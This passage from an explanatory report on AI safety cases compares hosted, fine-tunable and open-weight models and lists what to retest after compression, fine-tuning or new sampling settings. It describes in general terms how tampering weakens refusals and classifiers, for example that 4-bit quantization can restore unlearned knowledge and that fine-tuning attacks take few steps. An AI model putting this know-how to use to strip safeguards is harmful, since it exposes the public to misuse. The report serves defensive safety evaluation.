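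Changes to the model could create another shared weakness. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 include classifiers that read the model's activations. Fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its activations, which could weaken both its refusals and such a classifier. A filter that reads only text doesn't have this problem.

### Three kinds of access

| Access | What an attacker can change | Safeguards outside the model | Most suitable arguments |
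|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | prompts, number of attempts, any settings the vendor exposes | filters, monitoring, bans, quick repairs | control and trustworthiness |
| Hosted model with fine-tuning | also the weights, through data the vendor can screen | the same, plus data screening and tests of each new version | control, with fresh evidence for each version |
| Open weights | everything | none that the user can't remove | inability |

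For a hosted model, resistance to tampering matters mainly if someone steals the weights. The developer can use evidence about security to support the assumption that nobody will. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, for example, mentions stricter isolation and encrypted copies of the model. If someone does steal the weights, the hosted model's safety case no longer applies, because the thief can run the model without its filters. In the formula, the filter's failure rate q becomes 100 percent, so the joint failure rate is p.

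A vendor that offers fine-tuning can't assume that every fine-tuned version will still refuse what the original model refused. It can protect the safeguards during training, repair them afterward, or decline to host a version that fails the vendor's tests. Hossain and colleagues note that these defenses require central control over fine-tuning, so they don't work for open-weight models.

The developer of an open-weight model can't recall it after release. If the model could do serious harm, the developer can only argue that society can withstand the misuse or that the release adds little to what other open models already offer. Wallace and colleagues used the second argument alongside their tests of ability. They also warned that a series of releases, each adding only a little, could eventually take open models past a dangerous threshold.

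Even a company that keeps a model's weights secret may need more than one safety case for it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two configurations of the same model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology, while Mythos lacks some of these and is available only to selected partners. Evidence that Fable's safeguards work is of little use in assessing the risk from Mythos, which depends more on who the partners are and how well they protect their access.

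### What to test again after a change

The example safety case includes a claim that the tested safeguards are a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones. Compressing the model, fine-tuning it or changing its sampling settings can make that claim false, even if nobody intends harm.

| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | refusal rates, unlearning, classifiers that read activations | borderline requests, jailbreaks developed against the compressed model, exams on the removed knowledge |
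| Fine-tuning, even on harmless data | refusal rates, resistance to jailbreaks | plain requests and jailbreaks, plus dangerous abilities if the new data could improve them |
| New sampling settings | refusal rates, number of attempts an attacker needs | many answers per request at the new settings |

An inability argument usually still holds after quantization, because rounding a model's weights rarely adds skill. The exception is a model whose inability comes from unlearning, since 4-bit rounding can restore most of the removed knowledge. New sampling settings can also weaken an inability argument if they make a rare correct answer easier to find.

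Some of these tests need little compute. Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks on their unlearned models took at most 50 training steps, whereas developing one GCG prompt attack took at least 5,120 passes through the model. A developer could repeat the fine-tuning attacks after every update and run the prompt searches, which need more compute, only after larger changes.

### What system cards and the European code cover

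The main robustness results in recent system cards for hosted models concern prompts. OpenAI's claim that Astra is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol rests on jailbreak tests, including tests over longer interactions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat site improved the results, so the results may not hold for a business that uses a different system prompt.

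A safety case can reasonably concentrate on prompts for a hosted model that users cannot fine-tune, as long as the weights stay secret and the vendor tests the version it serves. For an open-weight model, this focus would leave out the easiest attacks. OpenAI's card for GPT-OSS accordingly states that testing should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

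The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers more surfaces. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.) It requires developers to make safeguards robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaks, taking their release strategy into account. When developers judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin in case tests missed some of the model's abilities or attackers get around its safeguards.

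A separate appendix covers how hard evaluators must try to bring out a model's abilities. Its examples, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, tools and extra inference compute, which can include repeated attempts. Neither set of examples mentions quantization or activation steering, but the general requirements are broad enough to include both.

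Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can rely on it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI among the signatories. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose open-weight models appear in many of the experiments on tampering, are not on the list.

The code also requires developers to report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for considering a model safe would no longer hold. That part of the report could list the lowest precision, the sampling settings and the kinds of fine-tuning that the developer's tests covered, so that anyone who goes beyond them knows to test the model again.
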